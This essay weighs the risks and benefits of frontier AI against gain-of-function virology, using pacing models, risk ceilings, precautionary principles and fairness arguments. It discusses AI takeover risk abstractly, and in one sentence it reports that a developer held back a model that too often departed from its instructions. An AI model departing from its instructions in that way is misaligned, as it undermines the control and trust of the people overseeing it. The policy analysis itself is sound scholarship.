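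A hypothetical example shows how much irreversibility matters. A technology would bring 10 units of benefit a year for 20 years if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would bring no benefit and do 500 units of permanent damage.

- Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 500, or 130.
- Waiting a year and finding out for certain whether it is dangerous is worth 0.9 × 190, or 171, because society adopts it only if it is safe.
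- Waiting a year and learning nothing is worth 0.9 × 190 − 0.1 × 500, or 121, which is worse than adopting it immediately.

If society could instead reverse the damage by giving up 20 units, adopting now would be worth 178 units, and waiting would be a mistake even if it revealed the truth.

It also matters how people learn. The economist Joshua Gans finds that if they learn from using the technology, faster adoption is generally better. This is a good argument for releasing a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, because users discover its faults and the developer can correct them, but a poor one for releasing anything that could kill everyone the first time it goes wrong. The same applies to an engineered flu strain, since the only conclusive test of whether it spreads between people is an outbreak. The 2014 funding pause at least let people learn something without an outbreak, because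 the government used it to commission Gryphon's assessment.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

Slower development isn't automatically safer. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) separate risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with each technological advance. Gan writes that they show faster development can lower the total risk when staying at the current level of technology is unsafe. Suppose operating today's AI carries a 1% chance of catastrophe every month, and building the next model carries a 10% chance however long it takes. Taking ten months to build the next model instead of five adds about five percentage points of risk from the extra time, and the 10% stays the same. The slower pace helps only if people use the extra months to reduce one of these risks.

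Several proposals try to use the time in this way. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear, and focuses on minimising existential risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists the group's four options:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, with all computing power going to customers.
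- Minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%.
- A rule that developers may use only older models for their AI research, for example models at least nine months behind the frontier.
- A limit on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1% a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

### A ceiling and a deadline

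Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both the danger and the delay. His model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, a leading developer gets from the first to the second in 18 months. Its computing power doubles every six months, and it uses 50% of that power for research on stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

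The *hazard* is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already. In the model it equals

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *f*] × exp(−*S*),

where *F* is the AI's capability, *f* is how much capability rises each month, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The term *h*(*F*) is *state hazard*, the danger of operating a model of that capability for a month. The other term, *k*(*F*) × *f*, is *step hazard*, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both, and whatever researchers learn on early models continues to protect people from later ones. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). The 75% risk at full speed corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

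The regulator's limit on danger is a *risk ceiling* of 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The limit on delay is a *deadline* under which no stage of development may run more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise take the lead. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. If the developer put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total, at the productivity Gan assumes. The deadline allows 30 months. So if safety research is less than about 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

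The developer also has to do the capability research in those 30 months, and Gan describes a policy that makes room for it. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original 18-month path using 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, with the rest still going to safety. This policy works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At exactly that productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%. The 75% probability at full speed is based on the productivity originally assumed, and it would be higher if safety research were less productive.

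Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The policy is harsher than that figure suggests, since they would get no service for the first 30 months. The five-year loss looks small because later models are much more valuable in the scenario. If takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the loss would be 43%.

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the developer can also keep both promises under a milder version of the policy. It spends 7.5 months on safety and then continues to serve customers while it develops stronger models. Customers lose 4.1% of services over five years and about half of those in the first two years, and the risk of catastrophe is again 8%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be valuable, because a regulator who could rule out the pessimistic cases wouldn't have to impose a policy that sacrifices so much service.

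Some reductions in risk don't require any delay. In his paper on allocating computing power, Gan considers shifting computing power from customers to safety research without taking any from capability research. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and most of the safety work comes early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead, it would fall to 14%.

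### How much the numbers can support

The size of these effects depends on judgments. The AI Futures Project supplies the 18 months, the 75% risk and the year a rival would need to catch up. It also judges that a system of outside risk assessments would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, and infers from the drop in risk that a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this rate. Someone who thinks that outside assessments would reduce risk less, or that they are less like a pause, would get a different number.

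The 75% figure is also much higher than most estimates. Gan cites forecasters who give a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and AI researchers' median estimates are lower, at 5% to 10%. He repeats the calculation with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and finds that safety research needs the same minimum productivity as before. But he also lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, so the result doesn't show that a year's delay is equally worthwhile when the danger is small.

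His model leaves out the deaths that worry Bostrom, but the two calculations are easy to combine. On Bostrom's figures, a year's wait gives the average person about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. If that year cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, the person's chance of living to benefit rises from 25% to about 90%, so even someone who cares only about people alive today should want the delay. If the risk at full speed is 5%, a year's wait raises life expectancy only if it brings the risk below about 2.7%. That may be possible, but the decision is much closer.

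A regulator also has to choose whether to leave the length of the delay or the level of risk uncertain. Under a risk ceiling, less productive safety research means a longer delay. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling holds development back by up to 25 months if research is half as productive as assumed, and up to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Fixed shares of computing power cause the same delay however well the research goes, but the risk could turn out much higher than the regulator expected.

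### Early or late

Bostrom wants the pause near the end of development, but in Gan's scenario it works best at the beginning. A 12-month pause at the start, used for safety work, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start lowers it further. Safety knowledge gained early protects people throughout the rest of the takeoff, and early models are also safer to use during the pause. By month 17 of the takeoff, the model in use is so dangerous that even a short pause adds more risk than it removes.

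Gan's answer changes if safety research on the final models is three times as productive as research on the early ones, and half of the early knowledge is no longer useful by the end. The best time to pause is then a little after month 9, but that pause lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, only 3 more than a pause at the start. Higher productivity alone isn't enough to justify waiting.

The disagreement is partly about what a pause involves. In Gan's model, people keep using the latest AI during a pause and keep running its risks. Bostrom considers a pause after developers have built a system but before they fully deploy it. If they can study the system without much danger, a pause at that late stage has smaller downsides, and they may learn more from it. Most of this advantage disappears if a powerful model can cause a catastrophe from inside the laboratory.

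### When waiting buys nothing

If nobody learns anything and nothing else changes, a pause only prolongs exposure to existing dangers. Someone who thinks researchers have no idea how to make superintelligence safe can't justify a short pause by saying it gives them time. She would need to argue for a permanent halt, or for a wait long enough that a new approach might appear.

Gan finds an exception, which comes from growing computing power. If safety research produces nothing and the developer pauses for the first 12 months, waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. But the developer then has much more computing power, so it passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster, which lowers the hazard by 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. Spreading the delay over the whole period by giving capability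 research less computing power also raises it, because the developer then spends longer at every dangerous stage.

The exception holds only if a given step in capability carries the same risk however fast it is taken. If rapid advances are more dangerous because people have less time to notice and correct problems, hurrying to catch up could cancel the saving. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause might backfire. Another is that people might decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.

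A pause can also fail because a less careful developer takes the lead. Suppose a leading company could launch now with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or wait a year and reduce it to 10%. If a rival overtakes it during that year, the rival will launch with a 40% risk. With a probability *q* that this happens, the total risk after waiting is

(1 − *q*) × 10% + *q* × 40%,

which is below 20% only if *q* is less than a third. A better safety programme raises the chance of being overtaken that the company can tolerate, and a more reckless rival lowers it.

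According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan treats that year as a fixed deadline and doesn't model how the rival would respond. Bostrom thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead, so a company has less time than a country. He still finds it relatively attractive for that company to pause and use its lead for safety work, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might never end, or it might push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries.

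Gain-of-function research could also move abroad to laboratories with weaker containment, and a pause in one country would then do little for safety. But that country would lose less by pausing than a country leading in AI would. If foreign virologists publish their findings, the pausing country's health agencies can use them as well as any other country's can.

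## When a precautionary rule applies if caution also has costs

All the calculations so far require a probability of catastrophe, and estimates of that probability vary widely for both activities. Precautionary principles offer a way to decide without it, though the costs of caution affect some of these principles much more than others.

### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, when serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread statement is stronger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established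 cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) calls weak versions of the principle a truism, since people buy smoke detectors without being certain of a fire. He still finds them useful against anyone who demands proof before acting. Nearly a fifth of Americans, for example, once agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure the problem was real. The weak versions make it hard to object to cheap precautions such as recording laboratory accidents or testing AI models before release, but they don't settle whether the research or AI development should stop.

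Sunstein takes from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, a list of four rules that runs from weak to strong:

- Regulators may act even though the harm is uncertain.
- Regulators should keep an activity some way below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- People who do something that might cause substantial harm must use the best available safety technology, unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk.
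- Regulators should ban such an activity unless its supporters can show that there is no appreciable risk.

The two sides in virology disagree about whether to ban the research, not about requiring the best technology, since Fouchier already defends his own by pointing to the quality of his precautions. The 2026 US policy is a ban, but only on federal funding. Under the strictest rule, virologists and AI developers would both have to stop their riskiest work, however different its benefits, because neither could easily show that it presents no appreciable risk.

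The philosopher Daniel Steel defends precaution with a historical argument, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He compared cases where governments reacted too late with cases that critics call overreactions. The delays did serious and lasting harm. The supposed overreactions often involved no regulation at all, or something mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Steel concludes that regulators have a bias towards delay which a precautionary principle can correct. His argument is a good reason to act early in both fields, but a moratorium on frontier AI would be much more expensive than these mild measures, so they are a poor guide to its cost.

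### Gardiner's conditions

The simplest precautionary decision rule is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 units and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, giving up a possible 8 units to avoid losing 1. Absurdly, it requires this even if the second option has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

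In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to certain situations, using conditions that John Rawls had suggested in his work on justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, they are:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
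- The other options have unacceptable worst outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic threats.

Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that several separate precautionary practices match people's intuitions better than any single rule. Even if so, Gardiner's conditions are useful because they show where gain-of-function research and AI differ.

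Gain-of-function research comes fairly close to meeting the conditions for applying maximin. The risk estimates differ by a factor of up to 40 million, a pandemic is an unacceptable outcome, and laboratory workers sometimes infect themselves. Most people would notice little loss if the ferret experiments stopped. But it is doubtful that stopping them would guarantee an acceptable outcome. Natural pandemics will keep arriving whether or not anyone does the research, and supporters say the research would make them less deadly. If so, the cautious option also has an unacceptable worst outcome, and applying maximin means comparing two pandemics. The comparison could still favor the critics, because an engineered virus might be worse than a natural one and safer research might provide nearly the same protection.

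With AI, the probabilities are just as unreliable and extinction is plainly unacceptable, but people dispute whether extinction is realistic. David Resnik, another philosopher in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts even a very improbable threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a close analogy. A catastrophe caused by AI probably passes this test, since many AI researchers take it seriously and OpenAI has already held back a model that too often departed from its instructions.

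The condition that people care little about the possible gains is much harder to meet. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI adds 32% to GDP by 2030, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would prevent most deaths from disease.

One reply is that people in rich countries already have enough. In Jones's model, with bounded utility and a risk aversion of 2, the average American has six-sevenths of the well-being that unlimited consumption could provide. She would still have a comfortable life without faster growth, so the minimum that caution secures is a good one.

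But this describes only the average American. People who have an incurable cancer or can't afford enough food have no acceptable minimum to fall back on. Rawls judges a society by how well its worst-off members do, so their situation is hard to dismiss. The sick and the poor would also die in an extinction, so they have reasons for caution too. Whether Gardiner's rule applies to them depends on whether they need the risky model. Money and existing medicines could help many poor people now, and specialised systems like AlphaFold may lead to some of the cures. If only a more dangerous general model could save them, Gardiner's condition fails in their case and his rule gives them no reason to hold back.

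The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently. On his reading, people care little about the gains if the worst outcome is so bad that no gain could make up for it. AI then meets the condition however large its benefits are. But this reading won't persuade anyone who thinks that some benefit could justify a small risk of extinction.

A related rule called *minimax regret* does count missed benefits. Regret is the gap between what people got and the best they could have had, and the rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the invented units used earlier, building an AI that turns out to be dangerous brings a regret of 10,000, while refusing to build one that would have been safe brings a regret of 1,000, so the rule favours holding back. It also favours holding back on experiments with a benefit of 1, because it ignores probabilities and the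 loss is larger than the benefit in both cases. It would favour building the AI only if the missed benefit were larger than the loss.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle because he thinks it "leads in no direction at all". Doing nothing also creates risks, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids every option. A ban on gain-of-function research might leave the world less prepared for a natural pandemic. A halt in AI might delay cures or let a more reckless developer take the lead.

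He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, which psychologists call *loss aversion*. They also tend to think of nature as benign, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and forget that regulation has side effects. Believing that nature is benign would make a laboratory pandemic seem worse than a natural one with the same death toll. Withdrawing ChatGPT would feel like a loss to a billion people, but the diffuse benefits of the next AI model are easy to undervalue because few people miss a cure that nobody has discovered yet.

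The objection works well against a rule that forbids an activity if it carries any risk at all. It doesn't show that stopping is as dangerous as going ahead. Someone can accept that a ban on the ferret experiments carries some risk and still think, after looking at the CDC evidence, that this risk is tiny. Sunstein himself writes that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, even though that is only one expected death.

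In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) later proposed a narrower rule that calls for precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. One reason he gives is that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Another is that politicians put off precautions that impose immediate burdens for distant benefits. He also argues that regulators should treat a danger with unknown probabilities differently from a calculable one. The point about politicians probably applies more to AI than to gain-of-function research, because voters would immediately lose something from a halt to AI development, while few would notice the end of the ferret experiments.

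*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends a companion rule for irreversible harm. When regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. In the earlier example, waiting a year to learn whether a technology was dangerous was worth 41 units more than adopting it immediately. Society should therefore be willing to pay up to 41 units for the option, though deaths during a delay are irreversible too.

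### Steel's test of consistency

Steel accepts that precautions have risks and builds this into his principle. It starts from the idea that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. A usable rule must specify a kind of harm, how much evidence of it is required, and a precaution to take. The precaution must be *consistent*, meaning that the same rule doesn't also recommend against it. It should also be *efficient*, meaning the least costly of the consistent precautions.

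The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Steel would choose a precautionary rule. Regulators first set a safety target and define harm as missing it. Then they look for the lowest standard of evidence that still gives a consistent rule. For gain-of-function research, suppose the harm is a pandemic that kills millions, and a conceivable path to it is enough evidence. The rule would then both support a ban and rule it out, because it is also conceivable that the banned research would have prevented such a pandemic.

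Suppose regulators instead require evidence that each important step can happen. The risk from the experiments plausibly meets this standard, since laboratory infections have been recorded and ferret results are some evidence about spread in people. The risk from a ban probably doesn't, because nobody has identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic. A ban on making bird flu more transmissible would then be consistent, but a ban on all gain-of-function research would not, because it would also stop work that vaccine manufacturers rely on. Efficiency might favour a less burdensome measure than either ban, such as better containment, if it met the safety target.

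For AI, the result depends on which harm regulators choose to guard against. If the harm is millions of deaths, a long halt may fail the test, because delaying major cures could also cause millions of deaths. If the harm is extinction, missed cures don't count against the halt, and the main objection is that a rival might take over from whoever stops. A company that stopped alone could then fail the test, but a halt that also covered its rivals would not. The difference in benefits between AI and gain-of-function research therefore matters mainly under the first definition.

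Steel's test requires both sides to say which harm they mean and to apply the same standard of evidence to the dangers of stopping as to the dangers of continuing. A supporter of AI who dismisses takeover scenarios as speculation, for example, can't cite a cure for ageing as a reason to hurry. Choosing a definition of harm because it gives the desired answer would defeat the purpose of the test.

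### Ruin and infinite losses

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would use precaution only against *ruin*, a loss from which a system can never recover. They compare ruin to a gambler losing his whole fortune and having to leave the game. For local harms, they accept cost-benefit analysis. They would allow nuclear power on a small scale, because the damage from an accident stays local, but want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants.

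Their first argument is that small risks of ruin add up. If each new generation of AI carries a 1% chance of extinction, the total chance passes 50% after 69 generations. Laboratory risks add up in the same way. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that each laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic. If ten laboratories work for a century, the chance of at least one pandemic is about 10% at the lower estimate and 63% at the upper. But ruin eventually becomes certain only if the risk stays high enough. If the first AI generation carries a 1% risk and the risk halves with each later one, the total never exceeds 2%.

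Taleb and colleagues' second argument is stronger. They treat the harm from ruin as infinite because ruin is permanent. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss. Since gains are always finite, no benefit can justify a real risk of ruin. This argument would support precaution more firmly for AI than for gain-of-function research, where even the worst estimates fall short of extinction.

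In this argument, a permanent loss counts as infinite but a permanent gain counts as finite. If AI doubled the lifespan of every future generation, the benefit would last as long as the loss from extinction. Jones found that such a gain could justify a 50% risk if all generations count equally. A better reason to refuse the gamble is that extinction can't be undone, while people who survive can still get longer lives later, perhaps by a safer method. How much risk a finite benefit can justify then depends on how much of that benefit would be lost by waiting.

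Treating ruin as an infinite loss also makes it impossible to rank risks, since a one-in-ten chance of ruin and a one-in-a-trillion chance have the same infinite expected loss. Taleb and colleagues avoid some absurd results by treating certain risks as practically zero, because life has survived trillions of small natural variations a day for 3 billion years. They also dismiss the worry that crossing a road risks ruin, because one person's accident doesn't spread. But they still need to decide which new risks are real, and AI's developers and critics disagree about that.

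"The Precautionary Principle" rejects the argument that a benefit can justify risking ruin. It compares the claim that modified crops will prevent famine to urging someone to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. It also points to other ways to feed people, such as using less American corn for fuel. This is a good answer where alternatives exist, but it leaves open what to do if there aren't any.

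### When stopping may also lead to ruin

If stopping also carries some chance of extinction, both options have an infinite expected loss and the argument no longer favours either. The natural repair is to choose whichever option has the lower total probability of ruin, so benefits matter only if they affect the chance of survival. Suppose humanity has a 2% chance of extinction this century without more powerful AI and a 3% chance with it. Under this rule, people should stop developing it, however rich or healthy it would make them. If AI would prevent enough other disasters to bring the total risk with it down to 1.5%, they should go ahead even if it had no other benefits.

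Taleb and colleagues would still be suspicious of building AI for protection. They warn that adding something new to prevent a disaster can create another one, and they prefer to remove the source of the danger. Their warning seems to fit gain-of-function research especially well, since it involves making dangerous viruses to prepare for dangerous viruses. Not training an AI model removes a danger, but enforcing a halt worldwide would require a new system with dangers of its own.

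In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) similarly demand that existential risk be reduced until it is negligible, whatever the benefits of AI. Unlike a break-even risk, this limit doesn't rise with the benefit. They hope people can enjoy the benefits once the danger is under control.

Waiting until the risk from AI is negligible makes most sense if the world without powerful AI is very safe. In the earlier example with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, the best time to launch was when the risk from AI had fallen to about 0.9%. If "negligible" means one in a million and safety research keeps cutting the risk by 10% a year, getting there takes another 86 years, during which other causes have about an 8% chance of ending humanity. Waiting would remove a risk of 0.9% by accepting one about nine times as large. But if other causes had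 only a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity each year, then under the same formula, the best time to launch would be when the risk from AI had fallen to about one in 100,000.

### Giving the worst case extra weight

It is possible to be more cautious than expected value recommends without ignoring benefits. The philosopher Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that reasonable people can give extra weight to bad outcomes. They start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement over it, multiplied by a number smaller than its probability. A cautious person might square the probability, for example. With a benefit of 1,000, a loss of 10,000 and a probability *p* of catastrophe, the improvement is 11,000, and going ahead is acceptable if

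(1 − *p*)² × 11,000 > 10,000,

which means that *p* must be below about 4.7%, roughly half the ordinary break-even risk. The table adds a much more cautious person, who raises the probability to the tenth power. The loss is 10,000 in every case.

| Rule | Highest acceptable risk with a benefit of 1 | Highest acceptable risk with a benefit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.01% | 9.1% |
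| Extra weight on the worst case (square) | 0.005% | 4.7% |
| Extra weight on the worst case (tenth power) | 0.001% | 0.95% |
| Maximin or minimax regret | None | None |

Extra caution lowers the limits on acceptable risk for frontier AI and gain-of-function experiments by about the same factor, so frontier AI can still justify about a thousand times as much risk as the experiments. The difference disappears only under the rules that ignore probability.

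Buchak thinks that people choosing for others whose attitude to risk they don't know should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. This supports the lower limits for both activities, because virologists and AI developers take risks on behalf of billions of strangers. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) also argues that avoiding risk is a better basis for precaution than dislike of unknown probabilities. If so, precaution would still be reasonable even if better data made the probabilities clear.

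### Mirror life

Mirror life is a case where a precaution has almost no downside. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, but life mostly uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to stop it from spreading through people, animals and plants.

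In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells. Nobody had made one, and the group thought doing so was probably at least a decade away.

The main practical benefit would be cheaper manufacturing of mirror-image molecules, which break down slowly in the body and might make good drugs. Chemists can already make many of these molecules without a living mirror cell, and the scientists wanted that work to continue. The organism itself would therefore add little benefit, while nobody can give a reliable probability of disaster and the worst case is terrible and perhaps permanent. Nearly every rule in this section supports not making it. It is also hard to think of a serious danger in not making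 one, so Sunstein's objection has little force and Steel's test is easy to pass.

The small benefit only partly explains the agreement about mirror bacteria. The ferret experiments also offered a narrow benefit, yet scientists have argued about them since 2011. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already made their viruses when that dispute began, and supporters believed the work would protect people from the same disaster that critics feared. No company or patient depended on mirror bacteria, and nobody expects them to protect people from the danger they pose.

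Selgelid proposes judging gain-of-function studies along a spectrum from acceptable to unacceptable, with no sharp line between the two. In his framework, the more important the expected benefit, the more willing people should be to accept risks they may not be able to manage. Mirror bacteria would be near the unacceptable end, since they might be impossible to recall after an escape and would provide little that chemists couldn't make in other ways. Frontier AI is much harder to place, because its worst case may be equally permanent but a billion people already use it.

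Precaution requires nearly everyone to cooperate, even in an easy case. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if many groups can do something dangerous, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. A group that went ahead with mirror life while others held back would gain little, but an AI developer that did the same could win its rivals' customers.

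## Fairness to those who bear the risk, and charging developers for it

Almost nobody who might die in a laboratory pandemic or an AI catastrophe has agreed to the risk. The break-even rule doesn't account for this because it compares total gains with total losses, regardless of who gains and who loses. Even if a favourable total shows that a risk is worth taking overall, it doesn't show that some people are entitled to impose that risk on others.

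### What a total leaves out

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Hansson (2004) gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only person able to repair it, who would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or she can release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The first option leads to 0.9 expected deaths and the second to 10, so minimising expected deaths means sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse to send him in because that would be unfair to him.

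The usual defence of judging risks by total expected deaths is that doing so saves more lives in the long run. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Hansson accepts this argument for road safety, but not for an event as rare and large as a nuclear war. The argument also fails for extinction, because it can happen only once.

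An absolute right not to be endangered would go too far the other way. It would forbid driving, since every driver slightly raises the risk to everyone nearby. Requiring everybody's consent would have the same effect, because a single person could veto any activity.

A possible compromise is to ignore very small risks. The limits most often proposed for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and Hansson finds few above 1 in 10,000. Suppose ten laboratories do gain-of-function work throughout someone's 80-year life. On Klotz's estimate of 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year, that person's chance of dying as a result is about 1 in 610,000. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, it is about 1 in 5,000. The research might therefore meet the 1-in-100,000 limit but not the stricter one, or it might far exceed both. An AI with even a 0.1% chance of causing extinction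 would exceed the 1-in-10,000 limit tenfold, so its developers owe people a justification.

### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden. He works out when by trying one rule after another:

- A risk is acceptable if it brings a greater benefit to anyone. This lets some people endanger others for their own gain.
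- The benefit must go to the person at risk. This would stop most traffic, since a stranger's driving does nothing for her.
- People may also impose the same risk on each other if they all gain from the arrangement. This allows driving, but not a factory whose neighbours never use its product, even if they use products from factories that endanger people elsewhere.
- The whole social system of risk-taking must work to her advantage. But a society could then give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside it.
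- The system must work to her advantage and also be equitable, so that she gets a fair share of the gains.

Hansson proposes the last rule as a preliminary criterion. Under it, a developer must give each person at risk a reason to accept their own exposure, and arguing that AI is good for humanity isn't enough. The criterion doesn't specify what share of the gains is fair, which matters a great deal when people expect the gains from AI to be so large.

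### Virology under Hansson's rule

Selgelid applies the rule to gain-of-function research and finds that the result depends largely on what counts as the system. If the system is all of science and technology, nearly everyone has benefited, but some people much more than others, so science as a whole would be unacceptable under a strict reading. Selgelid prefers a less strict version in which a risk becomes more acceptable as the system becomes fairer, because a small loss of fairness can be worth a large gain in welfare.

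The softer version is more realistic, but it defines the system so broadly that people could justify any dangerous experiment by pointing to vaccines and clean water. A better test would be whether the person at risk would be worse off if this experiment stopped and the rest of science continued. For a farmer in a country with few hospitals, the ferret experiments help only if they make a natural pandemic less deadly where she lives. If an engineered virus escaped, she would be less likely than someone in a rich country to get treatment.

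Selgelid says gain-of-function research can be unjust in three ways: some people bear more of the risk than others, the people at risk are unlikely to benefit, or those it harms receive no compensation. The ferret experiments could easily be unjust in all three ways. He suggests that wealthy countries funding such work should protect the most vulnerable people, make the benefits widely available and compensate anyone harmed, including people abroad. An enforceable promise to share vaccines would therefore make an experiment fairer without making it safer.

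### How AI's gains would have to be shared

Frontier AI has an initial advantage in fairness over gain-of-function research because many of the people at risk already use it. But what users get from it now would justify only a tiny risk of death, and people who don't use it get even less. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, half of the users would have given up chatbots for about $11 a month, or $132 a year. If a life is worth $10 million, a yearly chance of death of 1 in 76,000 cancels that benefit. At the average value of $124.50 a month, the figure is about 1 in 6,700.

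A larger risk would need much larger gains to justify it, and how much larger depends on each person's income. Jones concludes that people in the poorest countries, and poorer people in the United States, should be more willing than richer people to gamble on AI-driven growth, because extra money improves their lives more. The table shows the permanent rise in consumption that would make up for a one-off risk of extinction, calculated from his formula with a risk aversion of 2.

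| Consumption per year | Value of a year of life, in years of own consumption | Rise needed for a 1% risk | Rise needed for a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 2.6% | 38% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 6.5% | 200% |
| $80,000 | 13 | 15% | No rise is enough |

The richest person in the table already has 6.5 of the 7 units of well-being that unlimited consumption could give her. A 10% risk would reduce her expected well-being by more than the half unit she could still gain. The formula is least reliable for the world's poorest people. Below about $11,400 a year, it values a year of life at less than a year's consumption, which makes little sense because people must be alive to consume anything. Jones mentions this problem.

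His result describes the risk that people should accept for growth that reaches them, so it doesn't justify endangering the poor for growth that goes to others. If everyone starts at $40,000 and AI raises each person's consumption by 32%, each should accept an extinction risk of up to 3.9%. If the average rises by the same 32% but half the population gets all of the gain, average well-being still rises enough to justify a 3.1% risk. But the other half bears the risk without sharing in the growth, so Hansson's rule allows no risk unless they benefit in some other way.

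Paying each person just enough to make the risk worthwhile would meet Hansson's demand that everyone gain, but not his demand for fairness. For a 1% risk, someone on $20,000 would need only about $520 a year, and someone on $80,000 about $12,000. People would get less because they were poor, much like the lower class in Hansson's example. Equal payments would be fairer, and so would cheap access to new medicines, which would reduce everyone's own chance of dying. Free chatbots are a start, but their benefit is far too small to justify a 1% risk.

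### Voluntary and involuntary risk

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risks from the accident rates that society already tolerated. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from imposed ones that bring the same benefit. The risk of a laboratory pandemic is involuntary for nearly everyone, and so is the risk of an AI catastrophe. ChatGPT's users choose to risk a wrong answer, but cancelling a subscription wouldn't protect anyone from an AI takeover.

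Starr's factor would cut the 9.1% break-even risk in the earlier AI example to about 0.009%. But it would cut the limit for the experiments by the same factor, so AI could still justify about a thousand times as much risk as the experiments.

Starr assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between risk and benefit through trial, error and correction. In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues tested this by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought the existing risks were too high, and their ratings of risk had little relation to their ratings of benefit. This is a serious problem for Starr's method, because people may tolerate a risk without finding it acceptable.

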